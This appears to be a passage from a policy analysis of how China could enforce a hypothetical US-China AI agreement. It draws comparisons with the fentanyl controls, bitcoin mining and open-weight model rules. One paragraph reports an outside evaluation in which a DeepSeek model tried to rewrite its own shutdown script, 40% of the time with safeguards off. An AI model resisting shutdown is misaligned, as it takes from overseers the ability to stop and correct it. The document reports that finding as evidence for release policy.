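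Under the Foreign Trade Law, the Commerce Ministry and the Science and Technology Ministry keep a list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. A revision of that law, in force since March 2026, added provisions on protecting national security, according to Xinhua's *China adopts revised Foreign Trade Law* (2025). On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters.

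*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes the plan, drawing on an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Companies would have to register before exporting a listed technology. They could not export large models trained on what China classifies as "core data", and would face restrictions on models of any size trained on "important data". The draft was open for public comment until November 15. By October 22, two leading companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already complied by registering and had obtained permission to release models openly and license them abroad, according to the same account.

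The government can also stop a developer from leaving. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI agent company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, the Commerce Ministry began a review in January 2026. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, used its power to review foreign investment and told the parties to undo the deal.

The Communist Party has its own channels inside companies. The Company Law requires firms to accommodate Party organizations, and Party rules call for one wherever at least three Party members work. Some firms also have a state shareholder with special rights. In April 2021, a company with state owners, including a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A director can learn of a large project long before regulators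 receive an application. There is no public evidence that anyone has used these channels to stop a training run, and most Party organizations in private firms probably spend little time on technical decisions.

### The promise to control fentanyl

China has kept a promise to an American president by imposing new duties on its own companies. In December 2018, at a G20 meeting in Argentina, it told the United States that it would control all drugs related to fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. China said it acted partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2022).

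At the time, China controlled 25 variants of fentanyl individually. Manufacturers evaded the list by changing a few atoms and selling a variant that was still legal, as the Los Angeles Times' *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019) reported. On April 1, 2019, officials announced a definition based on chemical structure. Any substance that differed from fentanyl by one or more listed modifications would be illegal without a permit, according to UNODC's *Announcement to place all fentanyl-related substances under national control* (2019). Agencies added this definition to an existing list of controlled drugs, so they needed no new statute. The definition took effect on May 1, five months after the promise.

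The control worked against the fentanyl trade it covered. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) reports that 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017 came from China. The State Department wrote in 2025 that it had found "almost no" fentanyl arriving directly from China since the 2019 control.

Traders then switched to selling the chemical ingredients, known as precursors, to Mexican criminal groups, which made the fentanyl and smuggled it north. Brookings' *China and synthetic drugs control* notes that some buyers switched to the chemicals used to make precursors. Many of these substances also have lawful uses, which makes it much harder to write a ban that covers all of them.

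China was slower to close that gap. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2024) records that China suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States in August 2022. China did so in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The 2019 control stayed in force, but the two governments stopped exchanging the information that helped police find violators. They resumed cooperation after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023. China began controlling three precursors only in September 2024, although the UN had placed them under international control in 2022. It took more than two years to carry out this treaty obligation while relations were poor, compared with five months to keep the earlier promise between leaders.

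Progress since then has closely coincided with meetings between Trump and Xi. In November 2025, weeks after the two met, Chinese agencies restricted exports of 13 precursors to North America for the first time. They added more chemicals around the leaders' meetings in May and September 2026.

Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, told a House subcommittee that enforcement of China's published control lists should be judged by whether they led to refused export licenses, seizures, prosecutions and closed firms. She cited the chemical company Hubei Aoks as an encouraging example. When the US Justice Department announced charges against the company in November 2024, it said China's police ministry had reported making arrests and dissolving the firm. Liu cautioned that a single case does not prove systematic enforcement.

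Official Chinese statements are hard to interpret. The Chinese Consulate General in New York (2022) said that China had had no criminal cases of making, trafficking or smuggling fentanyl-type drugs since it controlled them in 2019. That could mean that companies obeyed, or that police found few of those that did not. The State Department judged in 2025 that enforcement remained "uneven and opaque". American deaths from synthetic opioids have fallen by about half from their peak. Liu thinks Chinese controls may have contributed but considers the cause unsettled.

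An AI limit would be easier to enforce in that only a few Chinese companies can afford frontier training and officials already meet them often, whereas chemical brokers are numerous and small. But while Americans could measure the success of the 2019 control by testing parcels that arrived in the United States, customs inspections would not reveal a forbidden training run in China.

Developers might get around a compute ceiling much as fentanyl suppliers got around controls by shifting to precursors. A company limited to 10^24 FLOP per run might train several smaller models and combine them, or use a foreign model's answers to improve its own. A definition covering a whole family of methods would be harder to evade, as it was for fentanyl, but researchers would probably find a technique the negotiators had not listed.

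### Can Beijing simply order compliance?

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms, thought speed was the main advantage of the country's political system. Cai quotes his claim that officials carry out central decisions "without interference from any other quarters". Cai broadly agrees that the executive dominates and that legislators and judges rarely check it. The quick action on fentanyl and DiDi supports this view, but in both cases the leadership knew what it wanted and an agency was clearly responsible for doing it.

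No Chinese agency specializes in testing the most capable AI models. Asia Society finds that the Cyberspace Administration of China handles online content and registration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and computing infrastructure. The police, intelligence services and army each handle part of the security risk. The China AI Safety and Development Association is sometimes described as China's counterpart to CAISI, the American testing center, but it is a network of institutions that does not evaluate models itself, though several of its members do.

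China's negotiators might not be able to deliver what they promise, because the Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks but cannot give orders to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission or the army. An agreement would work only if someone close to Xi made those bodies cooperate. Asia Society suggests Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, because he has responsibilities in both national security and internet policy.

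Many local governments have subsidized data centers and offered AI companies cheap computing, and they would lose investment and tax revenue under a strict ceiling. Bitcoin mining, which also uses large amounts of computing and electricity, shows how a national ban can weaken over time. After the State Council called for a crackdown in May 2021, provinces that had welcomed miners closed their sites within weeks. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to zero in July, then returned to about 22% by September as miners worked in secret. The estimates depend on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so the true fall may have been smaller and the recovery less sudden.

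A large training run would be harder to hide than a room of mining machines, because it needs thousands of advanced chips working together. The reporting clause's low thresholds would be much harder to enforce. A local official who found an unregistered cluster of 20 H100s at a university might see no reason to report it.

#### Rules for services, not training

The 2023 measures cover services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public there. A developer could therefore train a very large model for internal research without registering it. The CAC's tests would also reveal little about such a model's dangers, since they mostly check whether answers follow political and social rules.

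Chinese officials have begun to write about the dangers that an international agreement would address. In September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee and its national computer emergency center issued version 2.0 of an AI safety framework. According to Asia Society, the framework discusses cyberattacks, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of human control, and includes a system for grading risks. It is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking a binding rule.

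#### Open-weight models

Chinese developers compete with American ones partly by letting anyone download their weights. This would conflict with both the release and transfer clauses, and observers disagree about whether Beijing will keep allowing it. In July 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who said a change in the rules might be imminent. MacCarthy wrote the same month that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed.

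Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided whether to restrict them. Xi had urged countries to encourage open source in a speech that July, but he had also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and Chinese policy gives both goals equal weight. Later events favor Webster's reading. The October export proposal would put open release under government supervision, yet DeepSeek and MiniMax received permission within days.

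Companies are also setting limits. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to release the weights of a model already approved for its online service. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that this followed an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization. In tests without the provider's safeguards, a DeepSeek model tried 40% of the time to rewrite the script that would shut it down, compared with 12% when the safeguards were on. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards, which is a good reason to treat the two kinds of release differently. But DeepSeek wrote the policy itself and can change it.

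### How firms fared under binding rules

Sheehan argues that Chinese companies largely caught up with American ones while working under the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations. The argument responds to opponents of American AI regulation, who often say it would let China win.

The rules caused delays at first. Some companies waited several months for permission to release a model, and others gave up on generative AI and built industrial applications instead. China's best models were far behind when the rules took effect in 2023, and the gap seemed likely to grow. Then DeepSeek released its V3 model, which rivaled American models at a much lower cost and helped set off a sharp fall in American technology shares in early 2025.

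Sheehan credits this success mostly to researchers, capital and computing power, and does not claim that regulation caused it. He notes that greater access to money and chips has since helped American companies regain some of their lead. He also thinks the rules became less burdensome because officials met companies regularly for years and learned how the technology worked.

His account is good evidence that a country can require testing before release, as the release clause would, without crippling its developers. It is much weaker evidence about the ceiling clause, because China's rules controlled what models could tell the public, and a company could comply while training on as much computing as it could buy. Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 3×10^24 FLOP, by the usual estimate from its published size and training data, so the example agreement would have prohibited it.

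### Applying these means to the four clauses

China could adopt the clause on release more easily than the others. MacCarthy considers its existing pre-deployment review easy to adapt to safety, and Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) takes the same view in its title. The CAC could add tests for cyberattack and biological weapons skills to the assessment that companies already complete, and refuse to register models that fail. It would need help from technical institutes to design the tests and interpret the results. It would also have to extend the requirement to models that a company releases only to foreigners or only as downloadable weights.

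The transfer clause matches part of the October proposal. If the ministries adopt the proposal as drafted, a company will have to register before it sends model technology abroad or licenses it to a foreign firm, and officials could refuse transfers of models on the agreed list. But *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, even when the models fall under the controls. American law has a similar gap because its definitions of an export are old, but Chinese officials have chosen to leave this access unrestricted so that their companies can win foreign customers. The Commerce Ministry could reverse that choice before it issues the final rule.

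Registration gives the CAC some of what the reporting clause requires, such as information about training data and test results. It does not cover every training run above 10^22 FLOP or every cluster above 16 H100s. The NDRC and local planners know about large data centers because they approve projects and supply power, so Beijing could build a register of data centers by ordering them to share their records. It would be reliable for large sites but probably poor for small ones.

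A ceiling on training runs would need a new rule, but the State Council could issue one without waiting for the legislature. Meanwhile, officials could summon the leading developers and cloud companies and tell them not to begin a run above the limit. Most would probably obey, given how they responded on Nvidia's chips. But Beijing would have to want the limit, which would mean giving up models it considers important for growth and for competition with the United States. A company that doubted the leadership's commitment might expect officials to overlook a violation.

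### China and the United States compared

The table compares how each government could enforce the example agreement under the powers it had in December 2026.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours for an export letter; no quick route to a domestic ceiling | Days for a summons or suspension; about five months for the fentanyl control |
| Reach | Strong over exports, weak over training at home | Ministries can cover training at home if the State Council approves; current AI rules mainly cover public services |
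| Durability | A new president or a court can end an order | Officials can stop enforcing when relations worsen |
| Court review | A developer can sue and may win | Weak, and absent for general rules |
| Visibility to the other side | Lawsuits, leaks and audits reveal a good deal | Outsiders can read published rules but seldom see private instructions or enforcement |

The United States can sometimes act as quickly as China. The June letter to Anthropic, for example, took effect as quickly as anything the CAC did to DiDi. China's advantage is that its officials can also act quickly on subjects that existing American statutes do not cover, including domestic training.

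Chinese companies have a formal right to sue over an administrative order that names them, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes general rules and acts of state such as diplomacy. An official might argue that an order carrying out an agreement with Washington is an act of diplomacy. Cai adds that courts face routine outside interference. Courts do shape AI law in disputes between private parties. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's highest court now requires proof of fault before the provider of an AI program is liable for harm. That makes liability clearer for injured users and companies, but it would not help a developer resist a ceiling.

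Weak courts make it easier for China both to carry out an agreement and to abandon it. Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law provides that implementing a treaty must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. Rudolf (2023), in *China’s Foreign Relations Law*, calls this the law's most worrying provision because the terms are vague and officials can interpret them more broadly as relations deteriorate. If the United States sold weapons to Taiwan, China could cite Article 31 and stop enforcing the ceiling, and Chinese judges would probably not object.

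China's treaty procedure law requires the same kind of approval to leave an agreement as to join it, a rule that some American scholars want and call the "mirror principle." The rule offers limited reassurance because the Party leadership controls both decisions. A more practical safeguard is that China has no elections that could bring in a leader who reverses his predecessor's policy, as Trump did when he left the Iran deal and revoked Biden's AI order.

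The largest difference for an American negotiator is that little Chinese enforcement is public. In June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies turned off photo analysis in their chatbots during the national college entrance exam to prevent cheating. No regulator published an order, so foreigners could see that the feature had stopped working but could not tell whether officials had demanded it or the companies had agreed on it among themselves. If a company stopped a secret training run, foreigners would not see even that it had stopped.

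Beijing learns much more about American enforcement from public sources. The June letter to Anthropic soon leaked and led to a lawsuit and a public hearing in Congress. China could not always rely on such disclosures, because the White House has kept its review framework secret, but a long American failure to enforce the ceiling would probably become known.

American negotiators could therefore ask China to put each clause in a published rule with a technical definition, as it did for fentanyl in 2019, and to report the penalties it imposes. They would also need an independent way to check large data centers, such as inspections or monitoring equipment, because a published rule would show only that Beijing had given the order.
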